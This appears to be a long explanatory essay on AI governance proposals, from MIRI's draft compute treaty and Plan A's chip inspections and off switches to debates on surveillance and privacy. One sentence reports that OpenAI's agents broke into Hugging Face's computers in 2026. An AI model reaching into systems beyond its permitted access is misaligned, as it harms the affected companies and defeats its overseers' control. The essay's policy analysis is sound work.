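Shavit acknowledges that nobody has a proven method for telling a true training record from a clever fake, and that researchers have already fooled earlier versions of the test. Some chips would also have to be exempt at first, because climate scientists use the same chips and the software can't easily distinguish their work from AI training. Companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips that may lack the necessary security features. Once somebody has trained an illegal model, others can copy it and run it on home hardware.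 Stopping them would mean policing people's own computers, which Shavit calls "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

### The limits and inspections in MIRI's draft

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already offered draft text for a worldwide moratorium, at a time when few people had tried to write one. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and these are its main limits:

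| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² operations | No oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Report beforehand, get approval and accept monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, apart from approved exceptions such as medical technology |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a connected group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared, monitored facility |

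The ban on training starts slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, so it would forbid training runs of a size that developers have already completed. The limit on ownership would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. By the draft's estimate, those chips would need a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

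For training between the two limits, a developer would hand over the code and give officials supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors would have to be on site and approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list. Datacentre owners would accept continuous checks, which could include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of electricity use and remote off-switches for chips. They could usually keep their chips where they are, though some with smaller groups of chips would have to move them and use them over the internet.

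A country could also ask for a surprise inspection of a suspected site. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. Each country would face at most 20 of these inspections a year. But a council would have to approve each one unanimously, and its first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. The draft also relies on the two countries spying on each other. If sanctions and other pressure failed, members could sabotage or bomb a project, as Yudkowsky had proposed in his *Time* essay.

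Scher and colleagues cite ordinary precedents for much of this. In the United States, two government inspectors work permanently at each nuclear power plant, and slaughterhouses can't operate without a meat inspector present. These examples show that a free country can put officials inside private businesses without watching everyone, though they may not reassure a libertarian who also opposes government meat inspection.

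Besides limiting training, the draft by Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. Countries would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the forbidden work. Officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Monitoring these groups would affect far fewer people than giving everyone a freedom tag, but it would still mean watching people because of what they know.

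In an emergency, the head of the coalition's technical body could also lower a limit or widen the research ban immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it, and any council member could veto it. This protects against an official who overreaches, but not against two governments that both like having more power.

Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement creates some risk of authoritarian abuse. They think the present course is worse, because if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. A libertarian who fears concentrated power has to take this argument seriously. But it supports the agreement only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon without it, and the inspectors would have their powers even if that was unlikely.

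### Whether inspectors can protect privacy

The most expert objection comes from a specialist in AI computing who was a leading adviser to the US government on its chip export controls. Like Shavit, the adviser hoped to find a technical way to single out dangerous uses of AI chips without intruding on everyone else's privacy and freedom. After many months of looking, the adviser concluded that there probably isn't one, and knows of no real precedent for it in the history of computing.

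The adviser thinks supporters of chip controls are wrong to compare chips to uranium. Large amounts of uranium are useful for little besides bombs and electricity, so inspectors can follow the uranium to the power station without asking what anyone does with the electricity. AI chips are more like the electricity, since banks, hospitals and film studios all use them. Strict control of the chips therefore intrudes on all these users and gives whoever runs the system power over something everyone needs. The adviser fears that rulers could use this power to stay in office permanently, especially at a time when many democracies are weakening, and that the result might be worse than extinction. Milder rules, such as some export controls and a duty on sellers to know their customers, seem justifiable to the adviser.

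This objection is strongest against rules about what people may use AI for. A cap on the size of training runs would need much less monitoring, and inspectors may be able to enforce it without reading anyone's files. Scher and colleagues point out that training, as developers did it in 2025, needs far faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If a datacentre's connections are slow, its customers can use existing models for whatever they like but can't train a large new one.

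That solution gets weaker as the models improve. Scher and colleagues wrote that the AIs of August 2025 didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. If a model can do AI research, inspectors also have to worry about what people ask it to do, which brings back the whole privacy problem. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so an agreement signed today would already need more intrusive checks than the agreement they drafted.

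When Mowshowitz wrote that nobody was actually proposing a global surveillance state, the blogger 1a3orn answered with a post by someone in AI policy who saw no plausible future with human-level AI that avoided both global surveillance and centralised power. Mowshowitz had cited Shavit's paper as evidence that monitoring needn't invade privacy, but 1a3orn noted that the paper describes a research project with unsolved problems. Researchers are also learning to train models over the internet on scattered chips, which would get around datacentre inspections. 1a3orn expects governments to respond with more invasive inspections.

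Even if engineers solved every technical problem, 1a3orn doubts that governments would choose the version that protects privacy. And if machines come to do most of the world's important thinking, a government that decides which machines may exist will control the most important resource. 1a3orn allows that such control may still be necessary, but wants its supporters to admit what they are asking for, which seems fair. Mowshowitz and 1a3orn may both be right, since Mowshowitz is describing what people propose now and 1a3orn is predicting what their proposals would become.

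### When the limit reaches ordinary computers

A fixed limit on unmonitored chips gets looser every year, because AI developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. According to figures that Scher and colleagues cite, the amount needed has been falling by a factor of three a year. To stay equally strict, the limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three.

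A little arithmetic shows how soon it would reach people's homes. Suppose a good home computer has a sixth of the power of an H100, roughly that of an expensive gaming card. Sixteen H100s are then 96 times as powerful. If cheaper training and faster home hardware together gain a factor of *g* each year, the limit reaches home computers after

ln 96 / ln *g*

years. For *g* = 3 that is about four years. If home computers also become 30% faster each year, *g* is 3.9 and it takes a little over three. But if governments could slow the combined gains to a factor of 1.5, they would have 11 years, and at 1.1 they would have 48. Scher and colleagues set their limits below the level they expect to be dangerous, so a home computer that reached the limit wouldn't necessarily threaten anyone. It would use up the safety margin, though, and AI would start to resemble easy nukes.

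Scher and colleagues reject the option of continuing to lower the limit and inspecting homes when that becomes necessary. They don't know whether anyone could monitor consumer computers, and they are certain that it would be morally undesirable. This is their main reason for restricting research. They would rather control what several thousand specialists may study than what billions of people do on their own computers.

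A research ban has to be very thorough to work, because a single idea can produce a large jump in progress. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly two years of normal progress. A few people with a whiteboard could come up with another idea of that size, and outsiders might get no warning.

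The draft would also forbid research into better AI chips and better ways of making them. In an online argument about whether a long halt must end in tyranny, one supporter of restrictions was willing to go further if necessary and stop Moore's law, the long trend towards smaller and cheaper transistors. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so governments could probably enforce this. But it would also deny faster computers to everyone who wanted them for other purposes, such as forecasting storms. Bostrom thinks a halt to technology in general would itself be an existential catastrophe, though he favours holding back particular dangerous lines of research.

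The same supporter suggested that chips costing more than about $1,000 should run only software with an approved digital signature. iPhones and games consoles already work this way, and most owners don't mind. An opponent replied that people who dislike the iPhone's restrictions can get a computer without them. If the law required signatures on every powerful chip, whoever approved the software would decide what people could do with their own property.

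They also disagreed about how urgent this is. The supporter thought that with such measures it would take more than a hundred years before dangerous AI could run on ordinary hardware, and was about 85% confident that cutting off large industrial investment would be enough. Another participant thought that without limits on research, somebody could use a modest set of computers to train a model better than today's best within 10 to 15 years.

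Nuclear research offers evidence for both sides of the debate over how closely to monitor AI research. Physicists may legally study lasers that could one day enrich uranium cheaply, and the authorities step in only when somebody tries to build the equipment. This light approach has worked for decades, partly because nobody has found a very cheap way to enrich uranium. It might fail for AI if purely theoretical work produced a much more efficient way to build it.

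The length of a halt therefore matters as much as its strictness. If restrictions on research cut yearly gains to a factor of 1.5, a ten-year pause could end before the limit covered anyone's home computer. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could last for decades, which would require stopping progress in algorithms and hardware almost completely. Plan A, the slowdown that Alexander supports, would be shorter, so it could tolerate more leaks in its restrictions.

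## Plan A and the dispute over a surveillance state

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit whose forecasters include Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. It tells a year-by-year story of how the United States and China could slow AI down together, and comes with more than a dozen technical supplements. In the story, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Plan A is a recommendation, unlike the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, which was a forecast that ended either in extinction or with a few people in permanent control. The launch post, *AI 2040*, is subtitled "The least bad plan we currently know of".

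Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario is deliberately a bit optimistic, because it assumes that the government does what his team recommends. The team tried to be more realistic about China, which joins the deal only because it expects to gain from it.

### What the plan would require

Neither country trusts the other, so Plan A is meant to be safe to sign even with a partner who wants to cheat. Chip factories and customers such as Google would register with the government and accept inspections, and customers would need permission to resell their chips. Officials would trace the chips already in use through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they would find 98.5% of these chips. The chips would go to licensed datacentres that auditors from both countries could visit.

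Eventually each chip would carry software that let either government halt it. Cruder off switches would serve until the software was ready. New datacentres would be built where the other side could destroy them, such as in Canada and Mongolia, so that neither country could break the deal and keep its newest computers. Plan A calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

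Unlike MIRI's draft treaty, Plan A lets companies keep training better models. They would have to publish their training methods, list the size of their training runs in a public database, and prove that they are running the code they claim to run. The two governments would set a ceiling on how capable the models could be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it, at about the level of the best human experts, and set huge numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. If that succeeded, around 2040 the governments would give AIs final control of the nuclear weapons, so that no leader could use them in a coup, while humans continued to make government policy. Some libertarians would probably find this handover harder to accept than chip inspections.

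Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, as wanting the change to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". The authors don't want it to take much longer, because treaties break down. Alexander points out that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026 and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A government that had hidden 1.5% of the chips might also be able to build a superintelligence in secret after somewhat more than a decade.

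Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that its authors give Plan A or something like it a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Together these figures imply a 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and the world avoids catastrophe. The chance that the deal collapses is a separate quantity from the 15%, since a deal could collapse without killing anyone, or hold while the alignment research failed.

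### Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines

Several critics called the chip rules an Orwellian dystopia or a "global panopticon". Alexander answered them later that month in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He separates what a rule does to the thing it regulates from what its enforcement does to everyone else. The American ban on cocaine stops people from buying cocaine, but it has also led to no-knock raids, street searches and sniffer dogs at airports.

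He thinks chip rules would work more like the rules for Xanax and Adderall, which are legal but addictive medicines. Factories register and submit to inspections, pharmacies must prove they are secure, and each sale goes into a database that doctors can read. This is a nuisance for doctors and patients, who fill in extra forms and sometimes face shortages. But a month's supply of Xanax still costs about $14, and people who don't make or use these drugs hardly notice the rules. AI chips should be easier to regulate because fewer factories make them. He guesses that their price would rise by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing power falls by 30% a year.

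Alexander estimates that the rules would move the chip industry from about the 50th to about the 95th percentile of strictness among American industries. In a note, he lists the guesses behind this: 40th to 75th (his own), 20th to 95th (a chip expert), and 60th to 97th (Claude Fable, an Anthropic model). In all three, the industry ends up much more heavily regulated than most, but they differ on where it starts. A percentile also doesn't capture the part of the plan that worries critics most, a foreign government's access to an off switch, which few industries face.

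The comparison with medicines is only partly reassuring, because the same American law covers Adderall and cocaine and puts them in the same category. Enforcement is mostly paperwork for Adderall because licensed pharmacies have a lot to lose, but it is much harsher for cocaine because many people want to break the law and can hide the drug in a pocket. A giant datacentre is much more like a pharmacy, but if people could train dangerous AI on a machine under a desk, enforcement would look more like the war on drugs.

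### Home computers

Alexander answers that they can't. An H100 costs about $40,000, and ordinary laptops don't contain one. Linking many ordinary machines works badly, and the largest training run spread over scattered computers has reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, even with proper AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could use without being noticed.

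Rapid economic growth could change this. If production of consumer hardware were heading for about twice today's level, Plan A suggests considering two measures. Governments could sell a fixed number of tradable permits, or manufacturers could redesign their chips so that they couldn't train AI. Neither measure would require people to have a licence to own a laptop. Alexander describes the permits as a temporary tax and expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates.

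The 5% to 10% figure describes today's methods as well as today's hardware. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by a factor of three a year, the rate that Scher and colleagues cite, then after three years a model as good as today's best would take only

5% / 3³ ≈ 0.2% to 10% / 3³ ≈ 0.4%

of those machines. That is still millions of devices, but the safety margin would be shrinking even if nobody bought another phone. The authors hope to slow this trend by making companies publish their discoveries, which removes much of the profit from making them. Publication would also hand each discovery to anyone running a secret project.

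Some of Alexander's readers worried more about their own computers than about chip factories. One builds powerful home machines from old business servers, which become cheap when companies replace them. This reader would accept limits only on hardware too powerful to run from an ordinary socket, and feared the redesigned chips most. Another asked how a chip could be made unable to train AI but still able to render a game, when both tasks are mostly additions and multiplications.

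Other readers replied that AI chips are much more specialised than gaming cards, so regulators could set the limit well above anything sold to gamers. That is a good answer for now, but the redesign is meant for a future in which ordinary hardware is powerful enough to matter, and by then the gap between the two kinds of chip may have closed. One sceptic predicted that chipmakers would sell a chip just below any limit, that it would become the cheapest way to train AI, and that officials would respond with a far broader rule. Something similar has already happened with American export controls. Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just under the 2022 limits, and the government tightened the limits a year later.

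One author defended tradable permits as the "maximally libertarian" way to regulate. Permits do leave people free to decide who needs the hardware most, and the government doesn't have to know what anyone does with it. A locked chip is worse for a libertarian, even if it costs nothing extra, because it takes that decision away from the owner. Alexander treats the new chips as a good outcome because they make the tax unnecessary, but the reader with the servers would probably rather pay the tax.

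### The ban on new open-weight models

After 2030 the two governments would stop companies from training new open-weight models, but nobody would search people's computers for existing ones. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom. But he doubts that open-weight releases will continue anyway, since the best models already cost more than $100 million to train and companies may not give away one that cost $10 billion. Governments are also getting nervous about models they can't recall, and the United States has already temporarily banned Claude Fable because of what hackers might do with it.

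Plan A proposes open methods instead of open weights. A company could keep its finished model private but would have to publish the research behind it, so that anyone with enough chips could build something comparable. It predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander is less confident. He worries that a government might pass the ban, which concentrates power, without the publishing requirement that would offset it.

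Séb Krier, who works on AGI policy at Google DeepMind, objected to the claim that Plan A is closer to requiring open source than to banning it. He argued that forced publication would discourage companies from inventing anything, and that calling a ceiling on AI a way to spread it more widely is like calling rent control a housing-supply policy. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that less invention is the goal. It also argues that the main benefit of open source is that outsiders can check the software, and that training code is much easier to check than the billions of numbers in a finished model, which nobody understands. A reader disagreed, saying that researchers currently have more techniques for examining a finished model than for auditing its training. A co-author then conceded that most of the training data would be in a closed database that only AIs could check in full.

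None of this addresses the privacy case for open-weight models. 1a3orn points out that a medium-sized company can run such a model on its own servers, and that customers can choose a provider that promises not to look at what they send. Few people do this today, but 1a3orn compares it to strong encryption. If enough ordinary people use it, doing so doesn't make anyone a suspect, and everyone else can switch to it if their government turns on them.

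An author told 1a3orn that Plan A would still work without the ban. The author also expected that terrorists with open models would probably engineer pandemics eventually, which is a reason to keep the ban, though better defences might prevent the worst. So the ban is a precaution against misuse, and a government could leave it out without giving up the slowdown.

### Who could read the conversations

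1a3orn's most serious objection, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that governments could use the plan's verification equipment for surveillance. To check what the chips are doing, governments would tap the optical cables inside the datacentres, which would let them read what goes in and out of the AIs. Plan A predicts that nearly the whole economy will run on AI by then. Someone starting a business or running for office would plan it with an AI, so a government with access to the taps could read almost anything of importance.

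Plan A includes privacy rules under which some AI services would keep no record of what their users typed. But 1a3orn found that Plan A would cap these services at the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, or one for every 82,000 people. Services with a weaker, probabilistic privacy guarantee could use the equivalent of 100 million, and those with no such guarantee 100 billion. The strongest protection would therefore cover about one-millionth of the total computing power. Plan A also describes elaborate ways to stop a country from leaving the deal, but 1a3orn found nothing comparable to stop a country from dropping the privacy rules.

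Krier had also objected to the taps, and the authors replied that the American government can already see inside datacentres if it wants to. A president can take over much of a company's work under the Defense Production Act, or ruin its business with export controls. The taps would let the public and other countries see how companies train the AIs, which only the American government could find out now. Alexander adds that companies already watch their customers. For example, about a dozen people at OpenAI debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada.

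This is true, but a government that has to request records is more limited than one with direct access to them. As one reader pointed out, American officials now have to demand records from a company, and should have good reason to suspect wrongdoing. The company can refuse and go to court, and if it kept no records, it has nothing to hand over. Permanent taps would remove these obstacles.

Another reader hoped that companies in different countries would compete on privacy, and that European governments would audit the systems carefully because they wouldn't want to be spied on by one another. 1a3orn doubted that foreigners would get the same protection. The author's more useful reply was that the plan would also work if a much larger share of AI use were private. If so, raising the caps could answer much of the objection.

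### Who decides, and who could abuse the power

1a3orn also complained that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, governments ban a training method when most of them, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. If the United States and China disagree, they can argue, threaten each other, or destroy each other's computers. Nuclear deterrence has worked partly because radar can show whether missiles are in the air, but under this deal the warning would come from experts who disagree. A country whose economy depended less on AI might even gain from setting off the mutual destruction of computers.

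The author answered that the team had debated how much structure to propose and would welcome a better design, but that openness and mutual vulnerability would already be better than a race. In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo compared the arrangement to the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials from the two countries were in constant contact although they spied on each other. But those allies had a common enemy, and American and Chinese officials would first have to agree that AI was one.

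1a3orn wasn't sure that China would want the deal. The American lead in AI was perhaps eight months, and China was ahead in batteries, robots and electricity. The author replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign but the United States would have more.

Krier's objections were broader. He disliked the story format because it mixes forecasts with wishes, and the authors admitted this was a weakness. He thought they based one disputed assumption on another, including economic growth of 50% a year, and treated AIs as creatures with drives of their own. They answered that they had defended the forecasts at length and that engineers at the leading companies also talk about what AIs want. Krier preferred trial and error to a grand plan. The authors replied that their plan would allow ten years of trial and error, while a race might allow a few months.

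Krier's strongest objection was that the inspections would detect countries breaking the deal but not officials abusing it. He wrote that the worst horrors of the past came mostly from governments. The authors replied that their plan has no central planner and that anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban. That openness would expose a regulator who banned a safe training method, but it would do little about a security service that read private conversations, because the public record covers research, not surveillance. Krier also doubted that China's government would let the public watch its regulators.

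The authors accused Krier of misrepresenting them, and on some points they were right. For example, he treated their remark that no central planner exists as a complaint, when they meant it as a limit they had to work within. But several readers thought that many of the supposed misrepresentations were ordinary disagreements. Someone can understand that the companies would stay private and still think that so much control amounts to nationalising them.

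The plan may be no easier to carry out in Washington. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that an American president can't simply reorganise private datacentres, because Congress controls the money, courts protect property and the Senate must consent to treaties. These obstacles make the plan less likely, but they would also protect people from its abuse. A president who got round them to adopt Plan A quickly would weaken the protections the plan later relies on.

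### What to compare the plan with

Alexander mostly judges Plan A by its rules. He lists what they would forbid, finds a comparable industry and concludes that most people would notice little. Ramez Naam also goes through the restrictions, but concludes that they violate at least the spirit of the American constitution's protections for speech and against unreasonable searches. He accepts that the plan is meant to prevent tyranny, but he thinks that many tyrannies of the twentieth century began with good intentions. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz replies that free countries have lived with income tax records, wartime controls and Covid lockdowns without becoming dictatorships. He doesn't endorse Plan A, but he wants critics to say which restrictions they would remove.

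A commenter on 1a3orn's post argued that good rules might not be enough. For any plan that spreads power, the commenter said, there is a similar plan that leaves power with the governments carrying it out, and those governments would prefer it. They could keep the taps and the off switches and drop the privacy rules. The author replied that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that several governments sharing control is much better than one dictator.

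Without the plan, the authors expect a race that ends with one company or government controlling the strongest AI, if anyone controls it at all, and they judge the plan against that outcome. Alexander says that critics who reject Plan A should offer another way to prevent this. Krier would deal with most problems as they arise and take precautions against a few dangers, such as engineered diseases. That is a reasonable alternative if AI spreads gradually among many competitors, but a poor one if the leader can gain a large lead in a few months.

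Some invented numbers show how these judgements interact. Suppose that a few firms or states have a 30% chance of gaining permanent control without the plan. The chance is 10% if governments carry out the whole plan, and 50% if they keep control of the chips but drop the openness and privacy. If *q* is the chance that they carry out the whole plan, adopting it reduces the danger when

0.1*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) < 0.3

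which means that *q* must be more than 50%. Someone who puts the danger without the plan at 15% would need *q* to be above 87.5%, and someone who puts it below 10% would reject the plan even if governments followed every word of it. A person who also expects the race to end in extinction could accept a much lower *q*.

Mowshowitz observes that most people who call chip controls authoritarian don't expect superintelligence soon. This makes sense, since they see little danger in doing without the plan. But one of the readers who questioned the reply to Krier firmly believes in superintelligence, and said they distrust the plan partly for that reason, because the more powerful the machines are, the more it matters who can shut them off.

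## Classical liberals who accept narrow rules, and whether the rules stay narrow

Some people distrust governments as much as Plan A's critics do, but still want a few AI laws because they expect a government without any to do something worse. The most prominent is Dean Ball, the lead writer of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, he opposes pauses and bans on AI development, most rules about how businesses use AI, and taxes meant to protect jobs from it. He makes one exception, for catastrophic risks, by which he means enormous damage that people do by misusing advanced AI, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals and power plants. He doesn't include an AI deciding to kill everyone, because he doubts that this will happen.

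### Why Ball wants any rules at all

Ball thinks national defence is one of the main reasons to have a state, so a threat on this scale is the state's business. He also points out that AI companies are judgment-proof. In his example, someone uses an Anthropic model in a cyberattack that does $5 trillion of damage, when the company is worth $800 billion. If the chance of such an attack is 1%, the public's expected loss is $50 billion, but the most the company can expect to lose is

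0.01 × $800 billion = $8 billion

A precaution that cost $20 billion and removed the risk would be a bargain for the public and a bad deal for the shareholders.

His most important reason may be that security agencies will get involved whatever libertarians say. He expects the agencies to try to keep AI from the public once they realise it can be a weapon, an outcome he calls "the ultimate dystopia". Libertarians have mostly responded by denying that the catastrophic risks exist, which he thinks will delay the agencies a little at best. He would rather have people who distrust the state help write the rules, so that they can limit what it does. He wants private institutions to stand between the government and the AI companies. These would improve safety somewhat and give officials a feeling of control without giving them too much control.

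This argument can persuade someone who thinks the danger is small but expects the government to act anyway. However, it assumes that a modest law will satisfy the security agencies, which might instead use it as a starting point for broader rules. Ball's essay has no example of an agency that accepted such limits and kept to them.

### Waiting for the problem to take shape

Ball told Wiblin in September 2025 that he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% to 90%. He still thought a democratic government was "sort of meant to be reactive". He worried that early rules are hard to undo. For instance, he thought open-source AI might stop a $50 trillion company from dominating everyone else, but he was also willing to believe that it would prove terrible. A law passed too early could settle the matter before anyone knows how open-source AI will turn out.

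Ball doesn't always want to wait. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025, because new models that reason through a problem before answering had impressed him. He also makes an exception for very unlikely disasters, which he thinks markets and insurance may not handle well. Even then, he wants several imperfect defences instead of one perfect one. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers and the sequences they order. But if they screen only orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, a terrorist can order pieces of 49 and stitch them together. Ball would rely on intelligence agencies and disease monitoring to catch some of those who get through. He accepts the risk that someone could still build a dangerous open-source model, because ruling that out would require "massive government intrusion into private life".

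That is reasonable if society can survive an occasional failure. It doesn't work for the disaster Yudkowsky fears, since a defence that stops 95% of superintelligences would still let one through. Ball's moderation therefore depends on his doubts about extinction, which he explained to a congressman in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He said that researchers had made more progress on alignment than many of them had expected, and that intelligence is very useful but not infinitely so. He also thinks no AI will know everything, because a chip manufacturer that uses AI agents will insist on keeping its data from its rivals. He concedes that an AI might design a weapon that wipes out humanity, and wants strong biosecurity partly for that reason.

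His point about data is convincing if AIs stay where their owners put them. But a contract with a chip manufacturer wouldn't restrain an AI that breaks into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

### The article with Buchanan and the reaction to it

On 4 May 2026, Ball and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden on AI, published an article in the New York Times. The Foundation for American Innovation, the think tank where Ball then worked, reproduces the opening in *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026). The opening warns of immediate risks to national security and of a "distracted and sclerotic" government. According to AI Law Wiki (2026), Ball and Buchanan recommended tighter export controls on AI chips and mandatory safety audits for frontier models. An audit requirement goes further than a duty to publish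 a safety plan, because an outsider has to judge whether the company is doing enough.

Ball's former allies in the e/acc movement called him a turncoat and a "safetyist", as Compact recounts. A reader of his newsletter objected more specifically that controlling dangerous AI means controlling information, that any such rule would in effect ban open models, and that Anthropic and its competitors would benefit. Ball denies that he is secretly helping companies capture their regulator. He has since announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a policy team, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*. Critics can now point to a conflict of interest, though he held these views before he took the job.

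Compact raises a harder problem for classical liberals. They want to leave private industry alone because they fear grand projects to remake society from above. But some leaders of the AI industry say their technology may create a permanent underclass, and many people in the industry think they are building something that could run the world. Leaving the industry alone might allow the kind of project that classical liberals oppose. Ball replied that he doesn't expect a single AI or organisation to end up in charge. He compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, which was something most people had done to them, and which still made life better in the end. He admitted that a reasonable person at the time might have opposed it.

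### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who wants both sides to agree on warning signs before any pause, has a different middle position. His *My techno-optimism* (2023) proposes "d/acc" as an alternative to e/acc. The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as better vaccines, air filters that remove viruses, and software proved free of certain faults.

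He has a classical liberal reason for this. People want a powerful authority to protect them when attacking is easy, so making defence easier lets them manage with less government. His example is Switzerland, whose mountains made it hard to invade and helped it stay decentralised. In Bostrom's terms, good enough defences against engineered diseases would make a black ball less deadly, and governments would have less reason to watch everyone. People can also install defences such as air filters voluntarily.

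However, some defensive tools also help attackers. A program that finds faults in software for its owner to fix will also find them for an attacker. And Buterin's approach may not help at all if one AI becomes so capable that no defence works against it.

He therefore suggested a fallback in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). He preferred liability rules, but if these weren't enough, governments might prepare a way to cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed an approval every week. The same approval would work for every chip, so officials would have to stop all of them or none, and nobody could easily use this enormous power to punish a particular company.

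### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and Patel's warning

Early in 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk". If the designation stood, firms such as Amazon and Google could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

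The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote about the dispute that March in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, and his warning about regulation appeared again in April as *AI Regulation's Authoritarian Problem*. He thought the Pentagon was entitled to take its business elsewhere, and that he might have done the same, because no army wants to depend on a supplier that can switch off its equipment. But he objected to the attempt to damage Anthropic's other business.

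The Pentagon made this designation under a 2018 defence law meant to keep parts made by Huawei, a Chinese company, out of American military equipment. It also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 to keep factories running during the Korean War. Neither is an AI safety law, and safety advocates hadn't asked the Pentagon to punish a company for keeping its restrictions. But many of those advocates had welcomed Biden's 2023 order on AI, which relied on the same 1950 Act to make developers report their safety tests.

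Patel thinks a law written for AI would be worse. He says the usual terms, such as "catastrophic risk" and "autonomy risk", are so vague that they would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". An official could call a model manipulative for criticising the president's tariffs, or call it an autonomy risk when a company trains its model to refuse illegal orders. Patel's precedent is the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency used that word to justify collecting practically every American's phone records, on the theory that some might be relevant one day.

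He also shows how cheap surveillance could become. The United States has about 100 million security cameras. Suppose an AI looks at one picture from each camera every ten seconds, which is about 3.15 million pictures per camera a year. Each picture takes 1,000 tokens, the small units in which a model handles data, and a million tokens cost 10 cents. The yearly cost is

100,000,000 × 3,150,000 × 1,000 × $0.10 / 1,000,000 ≈ $31.5 billion

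Patel expects the price to fall tenfold every year, so it would be about $300 million two years later. This leaves out the cost of obtaining the pictures, since many cameras belong to shops and homeowners. But it suggests that a shortage of staff won't protect people's privacy much longer.

Unlike Ball, Patel doubts that open models would help much against the state. He expects that by 2028 the government will be able to use an open model for surveillance, even if every leading company refuses to help. Open models may therefore protect people from a dominant company while making it easier for the government to surveil them.

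Patel would ban specific harmful acts, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government surveillance with AI. A ban on cyberattacks gives officials much less to interpret than a ban on threats to national security. But such a ban, like a lawsuit, mostly works after the harm is done. He accepts that companies may need regulation to stop them from cutting corners on safety to keep up with each other, but says he doesn't know how to design that regulation safely.

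In November 2026 he moved his forecast for superintelligence much closer. His warning still applies, because the March essay already assumed that AIs would do nearly all military and office work within 20 years. An earlier arrival would give people less time to pass the laws he wants against surveillance. His assumption that many companies will stay close together in capability matters more. He wrote that if only one organisation could build overwhelmingly powerful AI, it shouldn't be a private company, so faster progress would weaken his case for private control if it let the leader pull far ahead.

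### Conditions on chip sales

The Trump administration set new conditions on sales of AI chips in January 2026. As Alexander describes them in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, chipmakers have to check who their customers are and make sure those customers check theirs. An independent laboratory has to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller reports. Customers must also promise not to disclose the trained parameters of any AI they build on the chips without telling the American government.

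The government imposed these conditions through export controls, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. Many safety advocates had wanted checks on customers but fewer chip sales to China, and the plan increased both monitoring and sales. Alexander says that hardly anyone noticed the conditions, and that he knows of no critic of Plan A who had objected to them. His complaint about the critics is fair, but the lack of attention also supports their fear that governments can extend their control over computing through technical rules that few people read.

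### The ban on Claude Fable

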